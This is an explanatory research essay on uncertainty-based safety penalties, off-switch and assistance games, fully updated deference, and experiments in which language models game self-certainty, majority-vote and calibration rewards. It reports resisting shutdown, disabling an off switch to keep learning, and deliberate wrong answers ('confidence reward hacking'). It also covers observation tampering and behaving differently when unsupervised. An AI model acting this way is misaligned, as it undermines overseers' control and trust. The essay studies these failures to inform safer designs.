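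A planner that searches more plans is more likely to find a bad one that escapes the penalty. If each of five models overrates a bad plan 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, all five overrate one bad plan in 100,000. A planner that compares a thousand bad plans will probably find none of these, but one that compares a million will find about ten. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because the models usually learn from the same data. If the robot's recordings never include mopping near a floor socket, every model may predict that mopping there goes as well as anywhere else. If a shared gap like this makes all five models overrate about 1% of bad plans, about ten in a thousand escape the penalty. Adding more models trained on the same recordings would not help.

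An agent that keeps learning can also lower the penalty through the data it learns from. It can practise near the socket under supervision until its models agree because their predictions are accurate. It can also choose data that makes the models agree without making them more accurate, for example by training some of them on the others' predictions. The spread of their predictions falls in both cases, so a designer has to compare the predictions with real outcomes, in situations the agent did not choose, to tell which has happened.

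The penalty can also discourage genuine learning, because a robot incurs it on entering an unfamiliar place, before it can learn anything there. A robot that plans only a short way ahead will stay out and learn nothing about the place.

### The value of waiting

The third approach needs no added bonus or penalty. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed that a robot should try to maximise a person's utility without being sure what that utility is. As in Nayebi's later version of the game, the robot can act at once, bypassing the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for her to approve or stop it.

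Let U be the value of the action to her, with 0 for switching off. If she knows U and chooses well, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting delivers max(U, 0). Without her, the robot can only compare the average value of acting with 0. Waiting is therefore worth

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

more than the robot's best choice on its own. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could have either sign. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare it to the theorem that free information never harms a decision-maker.

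The result depends on the person's choice carrying information. If she pressed the button at random, waiting would be worth a weighted average of the values of acting and switching off, which can't exceed the better of the two. The robot would then treat the switch as a random hazard and usually prefer to avoid it.

Let p be the probability that the owner wants the stack of papers gone. The value of waiting is 4p when p is below 5/9. Above 5/9, it is 5(1 − p), which is the expected harm that asking prevents.

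| Probability that she wants them gone | Clear at once | Wait for her answer | Value of waiting | Best choice if waiting costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −4.55 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Leave the papers |
| 60% | 0.40 | 2.40 | 2.00 | Wait |
| 80% | 2.20 | 3.20 | 1.00 | Wait |
| 90% | 3.10 | 3.60 | 0.50 | Either |
| 95% | 3.55 | 3.80 | 0.25 | Clear at once |
| 99% | 3.91 | 3.96 | 0.05 | Clear at once |

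When waiting doesn't reduce the payoff, the robot waits in every row. If waiting reduces the payoff by 0.5, to account for the owner's time and the delay, the robot stops waiting once it is more than 90% sure. At 95% it acts without asking, and one time in twenty it throws away papers she wanted. If its beliefs and the payoffs are right, this is still the better policy for her, because asking would reduce the payoff by 0.5 and prevent only 0.25 of expected harm.

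*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022) discusses the same trade-off. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game and is now usually called an assistance game.) A household robot that asked before picking up every mug would be safe and nearly useless. The post also considers a repeated game. Suppose there are 100 rounds, action *a* is worth −1 and action *b* is worth 1. The robot proposes *a*, and the person tells it to shut down. The robot correctly concludes that *a* is bad, but it has 99 rounds left to find something better, so it stays on and proposes *b*. Letting the person also answer "wait" solves this particular problem, because an order to shut down then means that no other action is worthwhile either. The post also notes that its disobedient agents typically pause or look for more information, and rarely carry out the plan the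 person has just rejected.

### Mistaken people and misheard answers

People make mistakes, and the robot has to allow for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They model a fallible person as one who allows an action of value U with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means more random choices. With β = 2, the owner of the papers allows a good clearance 88% of the time and a bad one 8% of the time. At 60% confidence, waiting still gains the robot 1.56 points. At 95% it loses 0.22 points, so the robot acts at once even though asking is free.

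If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², waiting is the best choice when

σ² × E[π′] > |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how steeply the person's approval rises with U, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain or the person is more discerning, and less reason when it has a strong opinion about the action. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions about the shape of the robot's belief and of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

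A very small rate of error in a person's answers can be enough to stop an agent from deferring to her. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) considers an assistant called Rob that may book a hotel for Alice. Rob believes that the booking's value to her lies anywhere between −10 and 90 with equal probability, so it is 90% sure that she wants it. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and deferring to Alice has an expected value of 40.5. If Alice's answer misrepresents her wishes with probability ε, the expected value of deferring falls to 40.5 − 41ε, and Rob stops deferring once ε exceeds about 1.2%. A noisy microphone or a person who isn't honest with herself could cause that much error. A more confident assistant would stop deferring at an even lower error rate.

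In this example, at an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth 39.7, while hearing Alice's answer and then deciding is worth 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. So an agent can be willing to listen to a human but still not defer. Neth adds that some agents would not want to listen either. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, and an agent that gives any probability to updating badly can have reason to turn down free information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, which designers might choose for safety, can also have reason to turn it down, because the evidence might mislead it.

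Neth accepts the reply that Rob is right not to defer when Alice's answers are unreliable, provided Rob started from sensible beliefs. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly in advance. If deference depends on the agent's prior (its beliefs before any evidence), designers have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

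Making the robot less certain than the evidence warrants is a poor substitute. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who programs a robot to distrust what it learns about its customer. The robot waited more, but it was most useful on average when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian value, and the loss from extra uncertainty grew with the number of actions it could choose from. In the example of the papers, a robot that could never become more than 60% sure would ask every time, even about obvious rubbish, and lose 0.5 each time.

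### Honest learning also ends deference

The value of waiting, like variance and entropy, is a concave function of the robot's belief, so honest learning from any source can lower the expected value of waiting but not raise it. Suppose the robot can search the owner's email without losing any points and come away either 95% or 5% sure that she wants the papers gone. Starting from 60%, it reaches 95% about 61% of the time. Searching and then deciding alone is worth 0.61 × 3.55 = 2.17 points, more than the 1.9 it gets from asking her, which loses it 0.5 points. If she might switch it off before it finished searching, it would have a reason to stop her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the off switch is the only source of information in their game, and that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

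A robot that plans with its present beliefs has no reason to fake this confidence. If it raised its belief from 60% to 95% without evidence, it would clear the papers at once, and by its present beliefs doing so is worth only 0.4 points. In this respect deference is more robust than a bonus or penalty on uncertainty, because the robot's score depends on U, not on its belief about U.

Training can still favour false confidence. Suppose the trainers deduct 0.5 points for every question but notice only one in ten of the wanted papers the robot throws away. When the robot is 60% sure the papers are unwanted, asking scores an average of 1.9 points in training, while clearing them at once scores 0.6 × 4 − 0.1 × 0.4 × 5 = 2.2. Training then strengthens whatever makes the robot act as if it were sure, much as rewarding a language model for confidence might.

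A robot can game a fixed rule such as "ask unless you are 90% sure", as it can any cut-off on belief. If the task reward omits the harm to the owner, the robot gains by choosing tests that are likely to make it sure enough to skip asking.

### Fully updated deference

The main objection to basing safety on uncertainty about human wishes is called the problem of fully updated deference. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised it, and Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it through an exchange between MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who helped design the off-switch game.

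In the post's example, an AI gives equal probability to three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer lunges for the off switch, so the AI correctly rules out the first theory. If it now guesses between the other two, or makes half of each, it expects to achieve half of the possible value, so it should allow the shutdown if people would achieve more than half on their own. But it could instead resist shutdown, find out which theory is correct and achieve the full value. Because it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist before it learns which theory is correct.

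Russell argues that a well-informed agent needs less correction. An agent that is still learning will act cautiously and ask permission, and by the time it stops asking, it should know what people want. Even if its final estimate were slightly wrong and people received 99.9% of the possible value, they would probably do better than by their own efforts. He also objects that the paperclip example requires a prior that gives zero probability to everything people really want.

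Yudkowsky replies that the agent will stop deferring once it expects to lose more than it gains by gathering further evidence, even if it is still uncertain. He also believes that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would settle on an estimate far from human values, and that the agent would then not let anyone edit the rule.

Their disagreement comes down to whether an agent could form a wrong view of human wishes that no further evidence would correct. This can happen even if the agent updates its beliefs perfectly. Suppose a robot is clearing papers, and its owner always stops it from clearing ones she wants to keep but also stops it by mistake 5% of the time when she wants them gone. If the robot was 95% sure she wanted them gone, her order to stop lowers this to 49%, and it obeys. If it was 99.9% sure, her order lowers this only to 98%, and it concludes that she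 has made a mistake. That conclusion is correct if the 99.9% came from good evidence, but the robot would reach it just as confidently, and wrongly, if the 99.9% came from a model that couldn't represent her reason for keeping the papers.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs scenarios in which errors in the agent's model of possible rewards remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. The agent does nothing to distort its beliefs in these scenarios, so this isn't gaming. But people trying to shut down an agent can't easily tell whether it ignores them because it has learned what they want, because its prior was wrong, or because training made it overconfident.

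An agent can also be well informed without being under human control. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she tells it. If it has worked out what she values, it can still shut down whenever it should. They call such a system shutdown aligned, and distinguish it from one that obeys shutdown requests, makes sure the user is in a position to make them when needed, and can always be switched off without harm. The last condition excludes an agent that protects itself by becoming indispensable. Russell's reply is a case for shutdown-aligned systems. People who doubt that they can specify the prior correctly want the other kind, because it lets them correct the mistake.

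### When each side knows something different

The original game assumes the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed this assumption and found that an assistant may act without asking a perfectly rational person, even when both want the same thing and asking takes no time or effort.

In the main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

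| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she learns nothing about the code from its question. She refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, so the average result is 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. She then knows that any code it asks about is modern and can approve it only on version 2.0, which raises the average to 1.75. This is the best they can do unless the assistant can tell her which code it has. If it could, it could always wait, and the average would be 2.

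Garber and colleagues show that trying to fix this by giving the person more information can make the assistant wait less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the best average result is 1, which she gets when the assistant always waits. If she sees the full number, the best average rises to 4/3, but the assistant now runs one of the two types of code without asking. Giving the assistant less information can also reduce waiting, as can letting it send messages through a limited channel. In some games, allowing one extra message changes the assistant from always waiting to almost never waiting.

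In these games, the assistant and the person both have accurate beliefs, and the assistant bypasses the person because doing so raises their shared payoff. Garber and colleagues caution that this payoff may leave out part of what people care about, in which case raising it is not enough to justify bypassing them.

Uncertainty about a person's wishes can give an assistant a reason to hide things from her. Emmons and colleagues prove that if she picks whatever looks best at the moment, the assistant may need to interfere with what she sees to learn her preferences. For example, if she can see that one product is both cheaper and better than another, she will choose it whether she cares more about price or quality. If the assistant hides its price, her choice shows how much she values quality. This incentive disappears if she can tell the assistant what she prefers.

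Carey concludes that designers should look for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. For example, a system might obey as long as one small, verified module works correctly, even if its prior is wrong. Nayebi's direct reward for waiting, which outranks the task, is a step in this direction. It makes the assistant wait however sure it is and whatever each side knows, which avoids both fully updated deference and the reversals that Garber and colleagues found. But the same reward would also make the assistant wait for the toddler in the driverless car.

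## What has been observed in language models?

A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities show how sure the model is of what it is writing. Since 2025, several research groups have trained models on rewards calculated from these probabilities, to teach reasoning without an answer key. These rewards are not safety penalties, but they work the same way: they use a number computed from the model's own beliefs as a substitute for something outside the model, in this case whether its answer is right. The researchers kept the right answers for testing, so they could see when the rewards stopped tracking correctness.

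### A fixed scorer and an updated one

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewarded a measure called self-certainty. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the model gives token j the probability pⱼ, its self-certainty at that step is

−(1/V) Σ log(V × pⱼ),

summed over the whole vocabulary. An answer's score is the average over all its tokens. The measure is 0 when every token is equally likely, and it grows as the model rules tokens out. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% score 0.43, while 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% score 2.08.

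In each update, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, wrote seven answers to each of 128 maths problems, and the algorithm made the answers that scored above the average for their problem more likely. The algorithm was not given the correct answers, but the model still improved from 54.4% to 61.2% on MATH500, a test of 500 problems. A copy trained with the correct answers reached 63.6%.

Zhao and colleagues then compared two ways of measuring self-certainty. In one run, a fixed copy of the base model scored each answer. In the other, the scorer was the model in training, so it changed with every update. Around the 100th update, the model trained with the fixed scorer learned to exploit it by adding a second, already solved problem after its answer. Its answers became much longer, and its accuracy on held-out problems collapsed. Training stayed stable with the updated scorer.

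The exploit probably works because the score is an average and a solved problem is easy to predict. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens with an average score of 10, and the model adds 300 tokens with an average score of 20. The overall average rises to 16, although the original answer is no better. The model raised its score by changing the text the scorer read, without changing the scorer's beliefs. Nothing suggests that the model planned this, since training would strengthen any habit that scored well.

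Zhao and colleagues conclude that a scorer that changes along with the model prevents this kind of exploitation, but some of their other results count against that. When they used the same recipe, with an updated scorer, to train larger models, training collapsed at the very start. Even before training, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 tended to solve its assigned problem and then move on to an unrelated one, and training strengthened this tendency. This is close to the behaviour the fixed scorer rewarded. Training became stable after they simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and sampled more answers per problem.

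How the score enters training also matters. In the main method, the algorithm treats each score as a fixed number and only makes high-scoring answers more likely. Hudson recommends the same precaution for the critic in the corrigibility transformation. When Zhao and colleagues instead adjusted the network directly to raise its self-certainty, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Direct adjustment can make the network more confident in whatever it writes, so it changes the predictive model as well as the choice of answers.

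Other measures of confidence led to different failures, all of them with an updated scorer:

| What the trainers rewarded | Model | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Low entropy at each token | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Write the same character whatever the question |
| Total log-probability of the answer | Qwen2.5-3B | Write very short answers |
| Average log-probability per token | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Write very long answers |

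The second failure is that a shorter answer scores higher even if the model is no surer of it. Each token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below 1, so at 90% per token, a three-token answer has a probability of 73% and a ten-token answer has a probability of 35%.

A collapse in accuracy doesn't prove that a model has gamed its reward. Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B on random rewards of 0 or 1, and this severely damaged it too. The evidence for gaming is stronger when the score rises as accuracy falls, or when it is obvious how the new behaviour could raise the score, as it is with the extra solved problem.

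### Longer training

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also trained Qwen2.5-3B on its own self-certainty with an updated scorer. They used the same 7,500 training problems and nearly the same settings, but their model's performance declined after about 20 updates.

| Updates | MATH500 | GSM8K (school maths) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4% | 64.9% |
| 20 | 58.3% | 77.8% |
| 40 | 52.6% | 75.6% |
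| 60 | 49.6% | 70.1% |
| 80 | 45.4% | 67.0% |

Zhao and colleagues had trained the same model for two passes through the problems and found that accuracy stayed near its peak. The two groups used different training software, and small differences in settings may explain the conflicting results. Whatever the cause, updating the scorer doesn't reliably keep training stable.

Training on the reward at first mostly improved how the model formatted its final answers, and then made its reasoning worse. Before training, the model got 291 of the MATH500 problems right, but put 31 of those answers in the wrong format. After 20 updates, it got 289 right, with only one in the wrong format. After 40 updates, it got only 261 right. (Zhang and colleagues give this last total as 235, but in their own breakdown by format, 235 is the number of wrong answers.)

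Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B for low entropy. In one example, the model had to find the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1. Before training, it found the correct remainder, −13x + 3, but kept rechecking it until it reached the length limit. After 40 updates, it gave the correct answer and stopped. After 80, it gave a wrong answer, −5x + 3, without checking. Words such as "but", "wait" and "check" became less common in all four models the researchers examined, and fell by more than half in Qwen2.5-3B.

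The experiment shows that rewarding confidence can remove checking, but the model may not be avoiding checks because they could produce evidence against its answer. A simpler explanation is that models tend to be unsure of their next token at words like "wait" and "but", which can introduce a check. A reward for low entropy therefore discourages those words directly, whatever the check would have found.

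Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, which had already trained on a large amount of mathematics, did improve, from 53.2% to 67.0% over 80 updates with self-certainty as the reward. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) think such gains are temporary. They compared many rewards that models generate for themselves and found that performance rises and then falls under all of them. The timing depends mainly on whether the model's initial confidence correlates with correctness, and much less on engineering choices. They argue that these rewards all strengthen what the model already believes, which helps when its preferred answers are correct and does damage when they aren't.

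### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Trainers can also measure confidence by asking the model the same question many times. An answer earns 1 point if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, with 32 answers to each of 16 problems per update. When they trained it on a set of 17,398 competition problems, its accuracy on separate tests at first rose about as fast as it did when answers were graded with an answer key. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates, before the model had seen every problem once, and then collapsed.

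The agreement score, a belief-based stand-in for accuracy, jumped just as accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to write what looked like random tokens, followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. If a model gives the same answer to every problem, its answers always agree with each other, so it gets the maximum reward.

A model can do this without losing the ability to find the right answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 updates of the same kind of training on science questions. In one, about dissolving sucrose in 100 grams of water, the model's reasoning correctly arrived at 68.4 grams of sucrose. In the other, about the top speed of a wheel, the reasoning reached the correct formula. Both times, the model then gave 0 as its final answer and received full reward. A safety term computed only from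 the final answer would not reflect what the model had worked out a few lines earlier.

The maths of the vote explains both the early gains and the collapse. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on any given question, this reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. If a model gives the right answer 45% of the time and its most common wrong answer 30% of the time, training on the vote would make it right every time. If the two figures were swapped, training would make it wrong every time. The proof treats each question separately, but the model can go further and learn to give the same answer to every question, because one network answers them all.

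Several changes delay or prevent the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues kept the model improving through three passes by training it on only the easiest third of the problems. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also takes a vote on a reworded version of each question, and reports that this stayed stable in tests on three Qwen models while ordinary majority voting declined sharply. He, Zuo and colleagues found that training on a small dataset also avoids collapse, even when the model's most common initial answers are all wrong. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unsettled when training without labels works.

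Shafayat and colleagues also used a fixed model, but got the opposite result to Zhao and colleagues. They had the base model vote once on every problem, stored the winning answers, and used those as training targets. Training became much more stable, and performance was about as good as with a fresh vote at each update. Because the answers were stored before training began, nothing the trained model wrote could change them. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the fixed model scored each new answer, so the trained model could learn to write text that the scorer would rate highly. This difference matters for any safety term that relies on a frozen model.

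In all these experiments, confidence or agreement was the whole reward, whereas a safety term is normally added to a task reward. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) come closer to that arrangement in *Know When to Explore*. They rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for correct answers and added a small term based on its certainty. The term rewards certainty on problems the model usually solves and penalises certainty on problems it gets wrong more than 40% of the time. Adding this term raised accuracy by 2.9 points on the 2024 papers of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and by 1.3 points on the 2025 papers.

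A correctness reward limits gaming because a model that always answers 0 loses nearly all of that reward. An impact penalty often lacks this protection because side effects may not matter to the task. In this respect, the experiments with no answer key may be the better guide to safety terms, although they are further from the usual formula.

### Wrong answers with accurate confidence

A model can also satisfy a reward term that depends on its beliefs by changing the facts to match them. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained models to answer questions and state calibrated confidence, meaning confidence that matches how often the answers are right. They found that some rewards lead a model to answer wrongly on purpose, because it can then state a confidence of zero and be perfectly calibrated.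 They call this confidence reward hacking.

One of their rewards has the form u − μR. The task reward u is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty R is the squared gap between the stated confidence c and the result, so it is (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. If the model tries its best, has a probability p of being right and honestly reports c = p, its expected reward is

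p − μp(1 − p).

If it answers with nonsense and reports zero confidence, it gets exactly 0.

| Chance of being right | Honest attempt, μ = 1 | Honest attempt, μ = 2 | Nonsense with zero confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0 |

With μ = 1, the model always does better by trying. With μ = 2, it does better by giving up on every question it has less than a 50% chance of getting right. Tan and colleagues also tested a logarithmic penalty, which punishes confident mistakes much more heavily. With that penalty, the model does better by giving up whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%.

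Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B Instruct on several datasets. In one, the model had to answer questions from a set of sources, but the researchers had removed two at random, which sometimes took away the information it needed. Its accuracy after training was as follows.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Squared penalty, μ = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
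| Squared penalty, μ = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

In relative terms, the losses were largest on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems, both faulty rewards drove accuracy to almost zero at every level of difficulty, although a model rewarded only for correct answers got 53% of the easy problems right. On BigMath, another set of maths problems, the squared penalty with μ = 2 made almost no difference. So an incentive to give up doesn't always make a model give up, and Tan and colleagues leave open what determines whether it does.

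The model's stated confidence in these cases is accurate, because when it answers "Unknown" with zero confidence, it correctly expects the grader to mark the answer wrong. A grader with perfect information would give the same reward, so the fault is in the formula, not its inputs. The behaviour resembles that of Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent, which arranges to receive easily predicted observations. It is also a concrete warning to designers about μ, because doubling the weight of a penalty for inaccurate confidence was enough to turn a sound reward into one that favours wrong answers.

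### Schemes that remove the incentive

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards avoid the problem. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. As c rises, f must never fall and g must never rise. Honest reporting is then optimal if

c f′(c) + (1 − c) g′(c) = 0

for every c, where f′ and g′ are the slopes of f and g. A model whose true chance of being right is c then gains nothing by reporting a slightly higher or lower figure.

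The expected reward must also rise as the model gets more answers right, because a model that gives up can still report its confidence honestly. For an honest model, expected reward grows with the chance of being right at the rate f(c) − g(c). This gap is smallest at zero confidence, so we only need to check that a right answer reported with zero confidence gets at least as much reward as a wrong one. Under the squared penalty, the right answer gets f(0) = 1 − μ and the wrong one gets g(0) = 0, so the reward is safe if μ is at most 1. With μ = 2, the right answer gets −1, which is less than the wrong answer gets.

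The logarithmic penalty fails the same check, because a right answer given with almost no confidence receives an enormous penalty. Tan and colleagues found that a version with about a fifth of the weight caused no visible hacking. In theory, that version still encourages a model to give up on questions it has less than a 1 in 203 chance of getting right, but designers can prevent this by stopping the model from reporting extreme values.

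Another way to build a safe reward starts from a quiz. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, and declining to answer earns nothing, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. The reward combines a separate quiz for every value of t between 0 and 1, and the model enters each quiz whose t is below its stated confidence, c. Adding up the results with equal weight gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. A model that is 30% sure averages 0.05 points if it tries and reports its confidence honestly. It would get 0 if it gave up and reported no confidence, so giving up never earns more than trying and reporting honestly.

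Removing the incentive to fail doesn't guarantee good performance. Qwen2.5-3B Instruct got 33% of the easy DeepMath problems right with the quiz-based reward, compared with 53% with the reward for correct answers only and 51% with the squared penalty at μ = 1. This is possibly because the quiz-based reward encourages effort only weakly when the model's confidence is low. At 30% confidence, the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer (f − g) is 0.36, compared with 0.6 for the squared penalty and 1 for the reward for correct answers only.

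These schemes also depend on a grader that has the correct answer and that the model can't influence, which most safety terms lack. They remove the incentive to fail on purpose in order to be well calibrated, but they wouldn't stop a model from misleading a grader that relied on the model's own beliefs.

### Models that act on what they see

The experiments so far concern a model's confidence in its own answers. A safe agent may also need to hold back because of what it believes about its surroundings, such as whether anyone is supervising it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested this behaviour by turning nine small gridworlds into text. Each world produces an observed reward, and some also have a hidden score for how well the agent did what the designers wanted. The prompt shows the grid, the agent's symbol and the available actions, but doesn't explain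 the goal or the rewards.

In one world, the agent is supposed to water tomato plants, but it can tamper with its observations by using a bucket that makes every plant look watered. The observed reward counts the plants that look watered, and the hidden score counts those that actually are.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
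| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Çağatan and Zhao describe the gaps for the two GPT models as consistent with exploiting the observation channel. The scores fit that description and show that language-model agents can end up with a falsely good view of their surroundings, but they don't show that the agents seek one. The models had no training on this world and no explanation of the bucket, so they may have used it without knowing what it did. Their observed rewards were also far below the maximum of about 55, so they didn't exploit the bucket fully.

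Another world tests whether an agent behaves differently when no supervisor is present. A short route to the goal crosses a penalised tile. The hidden score always includes the penalty, but the observed reward includes it only when a supervisor is present. Without training, all four models took the short route whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini had an observed reward of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4.

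Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models on the observed reward. These models showed no such gap between the two scores before training, but one appeared as they learned. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Since 40 is roughly the maximum, this model can't have incurred the penalty often when the supervisor was present. It had probably learned to avoid the tile under supervision and cross it otherwise, although Çağatan and Zhao don't draw this conclusion. If so, it would also cross the tile under supervision if it wrongly believed the supervisor was absent.

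In one attempted fix, Çağatan and Zhao added an uncertainty term, a bonus for entropy in the model's choice of tokens, hoping that the model would try other routes. A small bonus changed nothing. A bonus ten times as large made the model write incoherent text, and its rewards swung between large negative values. Incoherent text has high entropy, so it can earn the bonus without exploring the grid. The bonus rewards varied wording, but finding the safe route requires sticking to a different plan for many steps.

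A model can also behave well because of a false belief. In a world that tests whether agents accept interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a near-perfect hidden score of 41.3. Its written reasoning showed that it mistook the interruption tile, marked "I", for an item to collect. It walked onto the tile, and when it was interrupted, it concluded that it must have picked up the item. A model that understood the tile better might have avoided it. A high score for accepting shutdown therefore doesn't show that a model would accept shutdown if it knew what was happening.

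Training can also reinforce a false belief. In a world where the agent must cross an island without stepping into the water, the smaller Qwen2.5 models mistook water tiles for the goal, probably because both end the episode. The agent loses a point for every step, so a model that walked straight into the water often scored better than one that wandered and never found the goal. Training therefore reinforced both the behaviour and the mistaken reasoning behind it. The same thing happened with the 7-billion-parameter model, and the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal reliably in only one run.

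The island case is the closest of these to an agent whose beliefs shift towards whatever earns reward. But the reward there depended on the model's actions, not its beliefs, and the false belief survived because it led to actions that scored better than the alternatives the model had tried. A safety penalty computed from the agent's beliefs would directly reward a false belief that lowered the penalty, even if that belief didn't change how the agent acted.

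## Does a fixed reference model stop the gaming?

If an agent's beliefs can drift towards whatever lowers its penalty, designers can try calculating the penalty from a reference model instead of the agent's current beliefs. A reference model is a separate predictor or policy, usually a fixed one. It prevents the agent from lowering the penalty by changing its beliefs, but the agent can still game the penalty in other ways, which depend on what the designers fix.

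### What designers can fix

Designers can freeze a predictor's weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training. A frozen network still responds to new inputs, so it can register a crash, but it learns nothing more about how the world works. Designers can instead fix a prior and an update rule, so that the predictor keeps learning by a method they chose in advance. They can also fix the baseline policy, which defines what "doing nothing" means in the imagined comparison. With a language model, they can keep a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning and penalise the trained model for diverging from it.

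| What stays fixed | Altering observations | Choosing evidence | Altering the model | Altering the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor's weights | Open | Open | Closed | Partly closed |
| Prior and update rule | Partly closed | Partly closed | Closed | Partly closed |
| Baseline policy | Open | Open | Open | Partly closed |
| Copy of a language model | Open | Open | Closed | Not used |

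The entries marked "closed" hold only if the agent can't overwrite the reference itself. The counterfactual is only partly closed in the first two rows because the agent can still change the real situation on which the forecast is based, as with the car on a winding road where doing nothing would cause a crash. In the third row, the agent can't redefine inaction, but it still uses its own model to predict where inaction would lead.

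Fixing the update rule prevents more gaming than freezing the weights does, if the rule is Bayes' rule. Under Bayes' rule, the expected posterior equals the prior (the martingale property), so an agent can't expect to lower a penalty term that is linear in belief by selecting evidence or covering cameras. This holds as long as the fixed model takes the agent's own actions into account.

The fixed copy of a language model predicts what a trusted writer would do next, not what will happen to the vase. A penalty based on it measures how unusual an action is, which may have little to do with how harmful the action is.

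### What a frozen predictor misses

A frozen predictor that relies on the robot's camera also receives the image of the taped photograph. It may even be easier to fool than the robot's own model, because the robot has a record of applying the tape. Ordinary office footage probably includes no taped cameras, so a predictor trained on it has no evidence that the picture is false unless it also receives the robot's actions.

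A fixed predictor also goes out of date. Suppose the office installs glass partitions, which the predictor has never seen, and a collision breaks the glass half the time. If the predictor puts the chance at 1% and the penalty is 10 points for each expected breakage, the robot loses 0.1 points per collision instead of 5. The robot's own model keeps learning, so the robot may find out exactly which kinds of damage the penalty underestimates.

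Updating the predictor is also risky. Naiff and Goel warn that as a world model becomes more refined, its concept of low impact may diverge from what people mean by it. They compare this to a person who loses religious faith and no longer considers private blasphemy serious.

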